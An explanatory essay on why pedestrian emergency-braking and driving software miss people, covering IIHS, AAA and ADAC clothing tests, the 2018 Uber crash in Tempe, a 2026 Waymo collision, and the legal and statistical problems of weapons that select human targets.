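*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) compared a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, all from the 2023 model year. Each car had at least one forward-facing camera, and two also had radar. Kidd and Spivey work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund.

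### Four outfits and three light levels

An adult mannequin moved across a marked crosswalk at night, sometimes from the near side of the road and sometimes from the far side, while the car approached at 40 km/h. The mannequin wore one of four outfits:

- black clothing
- white clothing
- black clothing with a reflective running jacket
- black clothing with reflective strips, 3 centimetres wide, on the limbs and major joints

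The jacket and strips were retroreflective, meaning they send light back towards its source. They look very bright in a car's headlights to the driver, who sits just behind the lamps.

Kidd and Spivey tested each outfit with low beams under three conditions: no road lighting, 10 lux, and the 20 lux that the US Federal Highway Administration recommends for crosswalks. They also tested the black clothing with high beams and no road lighting. They repeated each combination up to three times, but stopped early if a car clearly wasn't responding or had braked almost to a standstill twice in a row. This gave 167 runs.

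The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of the 167 runs. The Honda hit it in 84% of its 55 runs, the Mazda in 88% of its 59, and the Subaru in one of its 53 (2%). Any contact counted as a collision, whatever the car's speed, so the Mazda had the highest collision rate even though it slowed by 41% on average, compared with 22% for the Honda.

The next table shows the average speed reduction on low beams, as published in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

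| Car | Road lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

At the lit crosswalk, the Honda slowed for black and white clothing but never for the reflective jacket or the strips. On an unlit road it didn't slow for any outfit, so those runs can't show whether clothing mattered. The Mazda never slowed for the strips, but it slowed by at least 30% for every other outfit at every light level.

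The jacket affected the Mazda differently. The car slowed more for the jacket than for black clothing on the unlit road, but less at 20 lux. Reflective material therefore doesn't always make a person harder to detect, and its effect can depend on where it is on the body, how much light there is and which car is approaching.

Each figure in the table averages only about four runs, about two in each crossing direction. That is too few to explain why the Honda slowed by 95% for white clothing at 10 lux but by 62% in brighter light. Kidd and Spivey did no significance tests because they had only three cars, which behaved very differently. The zeros are more convincing than the other averages because they recur at every light level and in both directions. The Mazda did not slow for the strips in any of roughly a dozen runs.

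### Why strips help drivers but not cars

Reflective strips on the wrists, ankles and other joints help human drivers because people are good at recognizing how a body moves. A driver who sees only a few bright bars in the dark quickly recognizes someone walking when the bars swing like arms and legs. Researchers call this the perception of biological motion.

A braking system may not use that clue. In a still image, the strips are just bright bars against a dark background, so software that examined each frame separately would miss the movement that helps a driver most. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have registered the strips on black cloth as separate pieces instead of a whole person. But they recorded whether the cars braked, not what the software detected, and they say it is unclear why two of the cars did not respond to the strips.

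The test doesn't show why the software failed. The developers may have trained it on few pictures of people in reflective strips, which would make the failure another case of distribution shift, like the somersaulting Marines. Or the software might have learned to treat very bright objects as part of the roadside, since road signs and marker posts also use retroreflective material.

It also can't show how the cars would respond to a real road worker, whose strips are usually sewn onto bright orange or yellow cloth. The cloth might make visible the outline that the black clothing left dark. Kidd and Spivey left that question to later research.

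### One collision in 53 runs

The Subaru stopped for the jacket every time and for the strips in all but one run. Kidd told Streetsblog USA that this proves "it can be done" (*Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can't See People in Reflective*, 2025). He is right that a car already on sale can detect a mannequin in these outfits, so the other two cars did not fail because of an unavoidable limit of the technology.

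The Subaru's single collision was probably worse than IIHS reported. According to the IIHS press release, the car still slowed by more than 80% in that run, which had strips and 10 lux of light. But in the study, the Subaru's average speed reduction over all 53 runs was 98%. If the other 52 reductions were all 100%, the remaining one must have been about 20% at most, because a larger one would have made the average round to 99%. The average for strips at 10 lux is 82% in the release's table, and the writer may have mistaken that average for the result of the single run. If so, the Subaru hit the mannequin at about 32 km/h or more.

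The Subaru's near-perfect score also makes it hard to tell whether the strips weakened its detection in other runs. A car that detects someone in black from 40 metres away and someone wearing the strips from 25 metres may stop in time for both at 40 km/h, but only for the person in black at a higher speed.

The test also doesn't show which part of the Subaru's design made the difference. In earlier IIHS track tests, a 2019 Forester had cameras but no radar, while a 2020 CR-V had both. If the 2023 models had the same sensors, the Subaru, which did best in the clothing test, was the only car in it without radar.

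### Dummies in black shirts and blue trousers

The CR-V had earned "advanced" in IIHS's official night-time evaluation, one rating below the Forester's "superior". IIHS had not rated the CX-5 at night. In the standard test, the adult and child dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers.

Test organizations need mannequins that look the same in every test to compare cars fairly, so a published standard specifies how a mannequin should appear to cameras and other sensors. Kidd and Spivey warn that this may encourage carmakers to design software narrowly around the mannequin, and they recommend adding outfits that change its visibility and shape. They don't claim that any carmaker has deliberately designed software this way, but it could happen unintentionally if engineers keep adjusting a system until it passes and nobody tests it with other clothes.

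The IIHS study used one adult mannequin, so dressing it in a wider range of clothes would still not show whether the cars detect children, wheelchair users, and people with different skin tones equally well.

### Real work clothes and children

Two motoring organizations have since run larger tests of clothing. The American association AAA tested a 2024 Honda Accord and three 2025 models, a Toyota Camry, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3. In AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), each car drove at the same 40 km/h toward an adult dummy crossing its path. The dummy wore its standard clothes first, then a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective strips. This outfit met ANSI Class 3, a US standard for high-visibility clothing that road workers and first responders commonly wear.

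The work clothes did no harm by day, when the cars avoided the dummy in 95% of runs, according to a fact sheet from AAA (2025). At night, some cars avoided the dummy more often when it wore the clothes, but others failed to detect it at all. Bright cloth under the strips therefore doesn't reliably solve the problem. The difference between day and night suggests that the headlights' reflection causes the trouble, not the colour of the clothes, although darkness also makes detection harder in other ways.

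In October 2026 the German motoring club ADAC reported tests of a Mercedes CLA, a Tesla Model Y, a BYD Seal, a Hyundai Tucson, a Dacia Duster and an Opel Astra. According to ecomento's *ADAC-Studie* (2026), the testers first found the highest speed at which each car could avoid a dummy without reflective clothing in the dark, then used that speed as the baseline for tests with reflective clothing.

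| Dummy's clothing | Result |
|---|---|
| Adult in an ordinary high-visibility vest | All six cars avoided a collision |
| Adult in standard reflective work clothes | Nearly all detected the dummy too late or not at all |
| Child in dark clothing | All six detected the dummy |
| Child in reflective clothing with a school bag | Nearly all failed |

Each car had already avoided a dummy in dark clothing at its baseline speed, so darkness and speed alone can't explain the failures. But that speed left no margin, so even a slight delay in detection could cause a collision. At lower speeds, some of the cars might have stopped in time. By comparison, all the cars stopped for the adult dummy in a vest.

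The result for the child is harder to interpret because the testers added both reflective clothing and a school bag, which changes a child's outline. Testing a child in dark clothing with the same bag would have shown how much of the failure the bag caused.

An ADAC spokesman says in wallstreet-online's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung* that the club's experts suspect reflective strips close to the ground confuse the software. Work trousers and children's clothing can have such strips, while a vest has none. This explanation fits the ADAC results and the Mazda, which slowed for the reflective jacket but not for strips on the limbs. It doesn't fit the Honda, which didn't slow for the jacket either, so the two cars may have failed for different reasons.

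ADAC also thinks the main fault lies in how the software classifies what the sensors detect, in which case an update could fix it, even on cars already on the road. Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí* notes that some of the six cars used only cameras and others used cameras and radar, so the failures can't all come from one type of sensor. Only the Mercedes detected a child in reflective clothing running out from behind a parked car, but even it sometimes braked too little or warned too late for the adult in work clothes.

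### What crash records show

Despite these results, crash records show that pedestrian braking has a clear benefit. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS studied nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes involving cars from the 2017 to 2020 model years. She compared the crash rates of identical models with and without the system, and allowed for differences in headlights and in the drivers' age and sex. According to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall and 30% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries.

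For nearly 650 of the crashes, Cicchino had details of the lighting, the speed limit and whether the car was turning.

| Conditions | Reduction in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% |
| Artificial lighting at dawn, at dusk or at night | 33% |
| Night, no road lighting | None |
| Speed limit up to 25 mph (40 km/h) | 32% |
| Speed limit 30 to 35 mph (48 to 56 km/h) | 34% |
| Speed limit 50 mph (80 km/h) or more | None |
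| Car turning | None |

The lack of any benefit on unlit roads at night matters because about three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in the dark. The 27% figure covers crashes of all severities, so it doesn't mean the systems prevent 27% of deaths.

The records don't compare clothing, so they can't show how many people were hit by a car because they were wearing reflective strips. Together with the track tests, though, they suggest that the strips are most likely to do harm on lit streets, where automatic braking would usually help and the strips could keep it from working. If the same system wouldn't have braked for anyone on an unlit road, it can't perform any worse there for someone wearing strips.

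Newer cars may do better than Cicchino's figures suggest. When AAA tested pedestrian braking at night in 2019, none of the cars avoided the dummy. In the 2025 tests, newer versions of those models avoided a dummy in ordinary clothes 60% of the time, though results varied widely between cars. As the systems improve for people in ordinary clothes, a failure to detect people in reflective clothes matters more.

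### Carmakers, ratings and the US rule

Mazda told Streetsblog USA that its engineers were already using the IIHS results to improve their systems, especially at night. Honda said it would analyse them closely but described the tests as "non-standard". Neither statement explained why the cars had failed.

Honda's description is accurate, and it is also Kidd and Spivey's main complaint. Official tests still don't require cars to recognize people in different clothes. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, greatly expanded its range of test situations in 2026 but doesn't vary the pedestrian's clothing, according to Auto.cz. Pedestrian braking has been mandatory in every newly registered car in Germany since July 2026, but ADAC says its clothing tests deliberately go beyond the legal requirements.

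The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs the New Car Assessment Program, which gives car buyers safety information. It had planned to add pedestrian braking to the program from model year 2026, but in September 2025 it postponed this by one model year (NHTSA, 2025). Jalopnik's *IIHS Launches New Attack In War To Make Heavy-Duty Trucks And Cargo* reports that IIHS has extended its own tests to cargo vans and heavy pickups, many of which earned marginal or poor ratings.

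In May 2024, NHTSA issued a separate federal rule, FMVSS 127, that would make automatic braking for pedestrians compulsory. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that new cars and light trucks would have to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). The original deadline for most manufacturers was September 2029. NHTSA estimated that the whole rule, which also covers collisions with other vehicles, would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

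The main carmakers' association sued in January 2025, and the court has put the case on hold. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. The change is still a proposal, though some trade reports, such as FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, present it as final. The other changes FenderBender lists concern test speeds and malfunction warnings, not clothing.

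NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, says in Land Line's *NHTSA* that automatic emergency braking "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency also cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Safety advocates call the proposed two-year delay unnecessary. IIHS's president, David Harkey, had already criticized the 2029 deadline as too late, though he welcomed the requirement to detect people in the dark.

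The carmakers object partly because of false alarms. Their association argues in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* that the current rule would make cars behave erratically. Its main example is a requirement to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph (100 km/h), which is unrelated to pedestrians' clothes.

A system that brakes for anything that might be a person can also brake when no one is there. Truck drivers have complained that the shadow of a bridge set off their automatic braking, and NHTSA is investigating 18 complaints of false braking in Freightliner trucks, some of which came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. A car designed to brake for every cluster of bright strips might also stop for road signs. The Subaru's results suggest that a car can detect people wearing reflective strips, but the study didn't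 measure how often any of the three cars braked for no reason.

### Whether to keep wearing reflective clothing

Kidd and ADAC both advise people to keep wearing reflective clothing, because they see the driver as the first protection and AEB as only the second. ADAC says the benefit of being more visible to drivers is much greater than the risk from a system that fails to brake.

Reflective strips can reduce collisions even if AEB fails to detect the people wearing them, as long as the strips help drivers enough. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people in dark clothes cross a lit street at night, and drivers fail to notice 20 of them. If AEB stops the car for half of those 20, ten people get hit. Now suppose another 1,000 people cross wearing reflective strips. Drivers fail to notice only four, but AEB doesn't brake for any of them, so all four get hit, which is six fewer than without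 the strips.

If carmakers then improve AEB so that it stops for 90% of people in dark clothes but still fails to stop for people in reflective strips, only two of the people in dark clothes get hit, compared with four of those in strips. The strips would now make people less safe, even though drivers would still see them as well as before. This could also happen if drivers paid less attention because they trusted the system to brake. The advice to wear strips is reasonable when drivers are watching the road, but there is no reason to expect strips to protect anyone from a car whose driver has stopped watching.

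## The fatal crash in Tempe in 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had equipped with its experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

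Unlike the detectors that the Marines and the patterned clothes fooled, Uber's system did detect Herzberg. It first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never labelled her a pedestrian, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame.

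### Second by second

The car had a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras. It was driving itself at about 72 km/h (45 mph), the speed limit, in the right-hand through lane. Herzberg was crossing from the left, at a place without a crosswalk. When the radar first detected her, she was in the left-turn lanes, about 107 metres ahead, and still had to cross the left through lane to reach the car's path.

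The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct how these labels changed.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Where the software expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car |
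| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Alternately nowhere and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but already partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software planned to steer around Herzberg to the right 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds before impact that was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency but held back its braking for a second. At 0.2 seconds it sounded an alarm and began planning a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h (39 mph), and braked 0.7 seconds after.

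Some older accounts differ because they rely on the NTSB's preliminary findings. Fortune (2018) reported that the system first labelled Herzberg an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was needed.

### Predicting a path without a name

The software predicted an object's path partly from how it classified the object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, so it predicted that Herzberg would pass beside the car. It treated an "other" object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

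Whenever the label changed, the software also stopped using the object's earlier positions. It couldn't determine from a single position which way Herzberg was moving, so after most changes it treated her as stationary. It could predict movement only after another measurement with the same label, and then it predicted the wrong direction.

Labelling her a pedestrian would not have fully solved the problem. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software did not treat crossing as a possible goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from the person's movement, but only if it kept labelling them a pedestrian.

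The NTSB says the system did not label Herzberg a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk, and Uber had not designed it to consider people who cross elsewhere. This explains the system's wrong predictions of her path better than its wrong labels, because it could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks. The bicycle beside her may have made her shape harder to classify, but the investigators did not test how the system would have labelled her without it.

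A program could have predicted the danger from her positions alone, without identifying her as a person, a bicycle or anything else. Between 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before impact, she walked about 3 metres, from the middle of the turn lanes to the edge of the left through lane, at roughly 1.8 metres per second. At that pace, she would cross the 4.1-metre-wide left lane and reach the car's lane about 2.3 seconds later, or 1.6 seconds before impact. The lidar detected her partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact.

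The car was still 74 metres away when the pedestrian entered the left lane. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², increasing by at most 5 m/s² each second. Even within those limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres, so it could have started braking as late as just over two seconds before impact and still avoided hitting her.

This forecast is easier to make in hindsight. Real measurements are noisy, and many people walk to the edge of a lane and wait for the car to pass. A car that braked hard for all of them would be a hazard. But a car that is warned early doesn't need to brake hard. Stopping within 74 metres takes an average deceleration of only about 2.7 m/s², and the car could have released the brakes if she had stopped walking. Because the software discarded her earlier positions, the car missed the chance to brake early and gently.

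### Holding back the brakes

Uber's system classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take more braking than its limits allowed. It then suppressed its planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began.

If the danger remained, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed, but only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it only sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even if braking harder would have made the crash less severe.

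Uber told investigators that it held back the braking because false alarms might cause needless extreme manoeuvres. Braking hard without need can be dangerous because the driver behind may not stop in time. Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't report how many of those followed a false alarm.

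The car's speed data put it roughly 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. These estimates show what its speed would have been at the point of impact under different rules, assuming the brakes respond instantly.

| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| Braking held back, as happened | 63 km/h |
| Immediate braking within Uber's limits | About 56 km/h |
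| The same, with the faster build-up Uber allowed after the crash | About 37 km/h |
| Immediate full braking at 0.92 g, the most police found possible on that road | Almost zero |

Under Uber's original limits, removing the one-second delay would have made only a small difference, and the slow build-up of braking mattered more. The crash was unavoidable under the rules Uber had set for the software, but the car's own brakes might have prevented it or made it much less severe.

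Suppressing false alarms in this way is especially dangerous when the software also fails to recognize people. If it had tracked Herzberg correctly, the car would have started slowing long before the situation became an emergency. The delay applied only when little time was left, often because an earlier stage had already failed. The software may then be unable to tell a false alarm from a person recognized too late, so a rule that suppresses the first also delays the response to the second.

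Volvo's own automatic emergency braking (AEB) could have served as a backup, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Fortune quoted Uber's explanation that this would "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". In the final investigation, Uber and Volvo said it was off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

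Volvo simulated what its automatic emergency braking would have done, using 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. The car avoided her in 17, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of the way, and hit her at less than 16 km/h (10 mph) in the other three. These are the manufacturer's own simulations and assume ideal sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

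### The operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. While the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards where she had put the phone 34% of the time. On an earlier lap, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Before the crash, she looked down for about five seconds and looked up only about one second before impact.

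Herzberg is hard to see in the car's video until about two seconds before impact, but the video makes the road look darker than it was. Four nights after the crash, police placed an officer in similar dark clothes at the site with a bicycle. A colleague driving towards her at 8 km/h could see her when the car was 194 metres from the point of impact. The test shows that the street lighting was good enough for someone to see a pedestrian there, but the distance is not a fair estimate for normal driving because the driver was going slowly and knew where to look.

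The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. This may be a cautious estimate. The investigators seem to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds needed to stop the car from the time to impact, but a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance than one that keeps its speed, so the operator would have had about a second more.

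Investigators treated the operator's distraction as an example of a wider problem that psychologists call automation complacency. People are poor at monitoring automation and pay less attention as it becomes more reliable. The operator had already completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself.

Uber had made the problem worse about five months earlier by replacing its two-person crews with a single operator. The company had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. When it did, it caught 18 other operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. It had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing.

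The NTSB named Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to the company's safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. In a separate finding that covered the vision system's mistakes, the NTSB said Uber had failed to manage limitations it should have anticipated. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators sometimes encountered people crossing between intersections.

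### What Uber changed

Uber resumed road tests in December 2018 with two people in each car. If the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a camera system alerted that person and a supervisor. The software kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and it treated crossing away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian's possible goal. Uber also removed the one-second delay, let the car brake to reduce the severity of a crash, and kept Volvo's automatic emergency braking switched on.

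Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software. It reported that the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at a distance of 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking more than four seconds before that impact. This suggests that the original sensors had collected enough information to prevent the crash. But Uber ran the test itself, on a case its engineers had studied closely, so the result can't show how well the new software would handle a different unusual pedestrian.

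Uber also said that false alarms had not increased since it removed the delay, but it was now testing at no more than 40 km/h (25 mph) on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A system that rarely brakes needlessly there might brake needlessly more often at 72 km/h (45 mph), when it has to react to objects farther away.

### A child behind a parked car in 2026

Some driverless cars now run with nobody on board who could take over. On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. The girl had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Police said she was outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). According to the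 NTSB, she reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance, and a Waymo employee in Michigan called the emergency services.

By Waymo's account, the problem was occlusion. In *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*, the company says its system "immediately detected" the girl as she began to emerge from behind the SUV. The car then slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 to under 10 km/h) before hitting her. If this is accurate, the car didn't have the 5.6 seconds of warning that the Tempe car had, and tracking her earlier positions couldn't have helped while she was hidden.

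Waymo did not say in that statement whether the software had labelled her a pedestrian before the car braked, or how it treats obstacles it can't classify. The crash therefore doesn't show whether Waymo's cars would brake as hard for an unidentified object.

The company also says its peer-reviewed model predicts that an attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). The difference matters because a car has more than five times as much energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph. But the comparison only covers what happened once she appeared, so it doesn't show whether a careful driver would already have slowed down beside a double-parked SUV near a school.

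One collision doesn't show how often Waymo's cars injure pedestrians, and Waymo's estimate of how a human driver would have done doesn't either. Measuring that would require the number of injuries and the distance driven, along with the same figures for human drivers on similar streets.

The US road-safety regulator NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened the case, mentions the school, the time of day, the other children nearby and the speed limit. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car was probably exceeding a 15 mph school-zone limit moments before the crash. The NTSB is investigating separately and had not determined a probable cause by September 2026.

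If Waymo's figures are right, the same braking from 15 mph instead of 17 would have stopped the car just before it reached the girl, though she might still have run into it. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes one proportional to 15² = 225. To be going 15 mph, the car would have had to allow for a child behind the SUV before its sensors could detect one.

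## Weapons that select people and the duty to spare civilians

A car that brakes only for the people its software detects can kill someone the software misses. If a weapon instead fires at the people it detects, a person it misses is not fired at, and the deadly error is mistaking a civilian for a fighter.

Some military software protects the people it detects. Suppose a missile is heading for an ammunition truck, and a program scans the area and calls off the strike if anyone is near. Failing to detect someone can then be deadly, as it can when a car fails to detect a pedestrian. A villager beside the truck could die because her shirt, like Weckert's, kept the program from detecting her, although the same shirt might save her from a weapon that targets people.

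Most of the detectors that researchers have tried to fool only have to distinguish people from their surroundings. A weapon's software must also distinguish lawful targets from other people. A weapon that attacked everyone it detected could score perfectly on a person-detection test and still kill every civilian in view.

### Ten fighters among a thousand people

In an invented example, a weapon searches a town of 1,000 people, 10 of whom are fighters. Its software correctly flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 2% of the civilians. Because civilians outnumber fighters by 99 to one, the software flags about 20 civilians (0.02 × 990 = 19.8) and only 9 fighters.

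The fighters then put on patterned clothes, and the software finds only two of them. The operators lower the threshold until the software finds six, which raises the false alarm rate to 8%.

| Situation | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flagged people who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| Disguise, same threshold | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| Disguise, lower threshold | 6 | 79 | 7% |

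With the lower threshold, the system finds four more fighters but also flags 59 more civilians, or about 15 for each extra fighter. This puts the civilians in much more danger, though they look and behave the same as before.

The result depends on who is in the area as well as on the software. On a stretch of front line where 500 of the 1,000 people are fighters, the original rates would flag 450 fighters and 10 civilians, so 98% of the flagged people would be fighters. For 95% of the people flagged in the town to be fighters, the software could wrongly flag no more than about one civilian in 2,100. A commander who knows a weapon's hit rate and false alarm rate therefore can't tell how many civilians it would endanger without also estimating how many fighters and civilians are in the area.

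A second look before firing would help if the errors in the two looks were independent. The software would then wrongly flag 0.04% of civilians twice, less than one person in the town, and would still find about eight undisguised fighters. But if a pipe in a man's hands looks like a rifle in one picture, it will probably look like one in the next. A different sensor or a human reviewer is less likely to repeat the mistake. After the fighters disguise themselves, though, the reviewer has to check 85 people instead of 29, and only six of the 85 are fighters.

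### Hiding from drones in Ukraine

Soldiers on both sides in Ukraine hide from drones under nets, trees and capes that hold in body heat. Much of this concealment is meant to fool a person watching the drone's video, so its success or failure is weak evidence of how well it would work against an algorithm. An operator might grow suspicious of a cold, cape-shaped patch in a warm field, while a detector trained on warm figures might ignore it. A cape might also fool the operator but not the detector, since clothing that held in the wearer's heat was only a weak defence against a thermal detector in tests by Zhu's team.

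Human operators have also killed civilians whom they could see clearly. The UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded in 2025 that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in and around Kherson, using drones that sent them live video. Those attacks don't show that machine vision confuses civilians with fighters, because people chose the victims.

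With some drones, an operator picks a target on the screen, and software keeps the drone aimed at it if jamming cuts the radio link. Because the operator has already recognized the target, the software only has to track that part of the image. A pattern computed to defeat a person detector might not affect this software at all.

The most specific claim about a weapon that picks its own targets concerns the V2U, a Russian attack drone. Ukrainian military intelligence calls it autonomous, according to Just Security, a US website on law and security policy. Ukraine is describing its enemy's weapon, and no independent investigator appears to have confirmed that the drone's software chose a particular victim.

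Campaigners are more confident in the broader claim that armies are now deploying autonomous weapons. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing from Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that wants a treaty, names Ukraine as one place where this is happening. But public information doesn't always show how far a human was involved in a given attack, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, and the physical damage doesn't show whether a person or a program chose the target.

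Nobody seems to have published a miss rate or a false alarm rate for machine recognition of people at the front, or a comparison of how well different kinds of concealment work against it. The closest published test of clothing is probably VFACamou's, in which researchers filmed a single wearer from a drone, far from any fighting. Better evidence would have to come from weapon logs that record who or what selected each target, how the software labelled it, and what was really there. Armies have good reason to keep such logs secret, since an enemy could use them to learn which disguises work.

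### Camouflage, perfidy and doubt

The main rules on whom an army may attack are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers wars between states. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it, while the United States and Israel are not but accept some of its rules as customary law. Its drafters wrote it for human soldiers and commanders, and it contains no rules specifically about software.

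Article 37 permits ruses of war, including camouflage and decoys. A soldier who wears a pattern computed to hide him from a detector is therefore on the same legal footing as one with leaves on his helmet, since neither is pretending to be someone the law protects.

The same article prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting the enemy to trust that the law protects someone, intending to betray that trust. Its examples include feigning civilian status, surrender or a disabling wound. A fighter who dresses as a farmer to get close to a patrol and then shoots at it commits perfidy.

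The drafters of the rule against perfidy could not have considered computed patterns. Suppose a soldier wears a uniform that any human would recognize as combat dress, but its pattern makes the enemy's software label him a civilian, which lets him get within range and attack. On a narrow reading this isn't perfidy, because perfidy requires betraying a person's confidence and he has deceived only a program. On a broader reading it is, because the enemy's commanders rely on the program to tell them whom to spare. The broader reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because if fighters often exploited the label "civilian", armies would stop trusting it and real civilians would lose the protection. Kwik notes in *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* that few people have explored how such countermeasures interact with the rules on perfidy and precautions.

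Article 50 requires an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian to treat that person as one. The protocol doesn't define doubt as a percentage, and states differ on how much they can accept. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the rule applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. The invented weapon would fail even that standard in the town, where 69% of the people it flags are civilians before the fighters disguise themselves. A high confidence score doesn't remove the doubt, because the score isn't the probability that the classification is correct.

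Lowering the threshold to find disguised fighters is especially hard to reconcile with this rule, because operators would be treating people as fighters on weaker evidence only because good evidence had become harder to get.

A fighter can also stop being a lawful target without changing clothes. Article 41 prohibits attacks on people who have been captured, who clearly show that they want to surrender, or who are too wounded or sick to defend themselves, as long as they don't fight or try to escape. Software that can tell uniforms from civilian clothes would still have to recognize raised hands and tell a wounded fighter from one lying in ambush.

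Better person detection does not solve this and could make it worse. Training on pictures of people crawling or lying down would make a car safer, but in a weapon it would also help the software find wounded soldiers, whom it must not attack. Disguises can also put surrendering soldiers at risk. If the software guiding a bomb towards a trench can't detect a disguised soldier there, it can't detect that he is surrendering and won't call off the strike.

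Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are not civilians, to choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. Operators would find it difficult to cancel an attack if the weapon selects its target after they have lost contact with it. They would have to guard against this before launch, for example by limiting how long and over what area the weapon may search.

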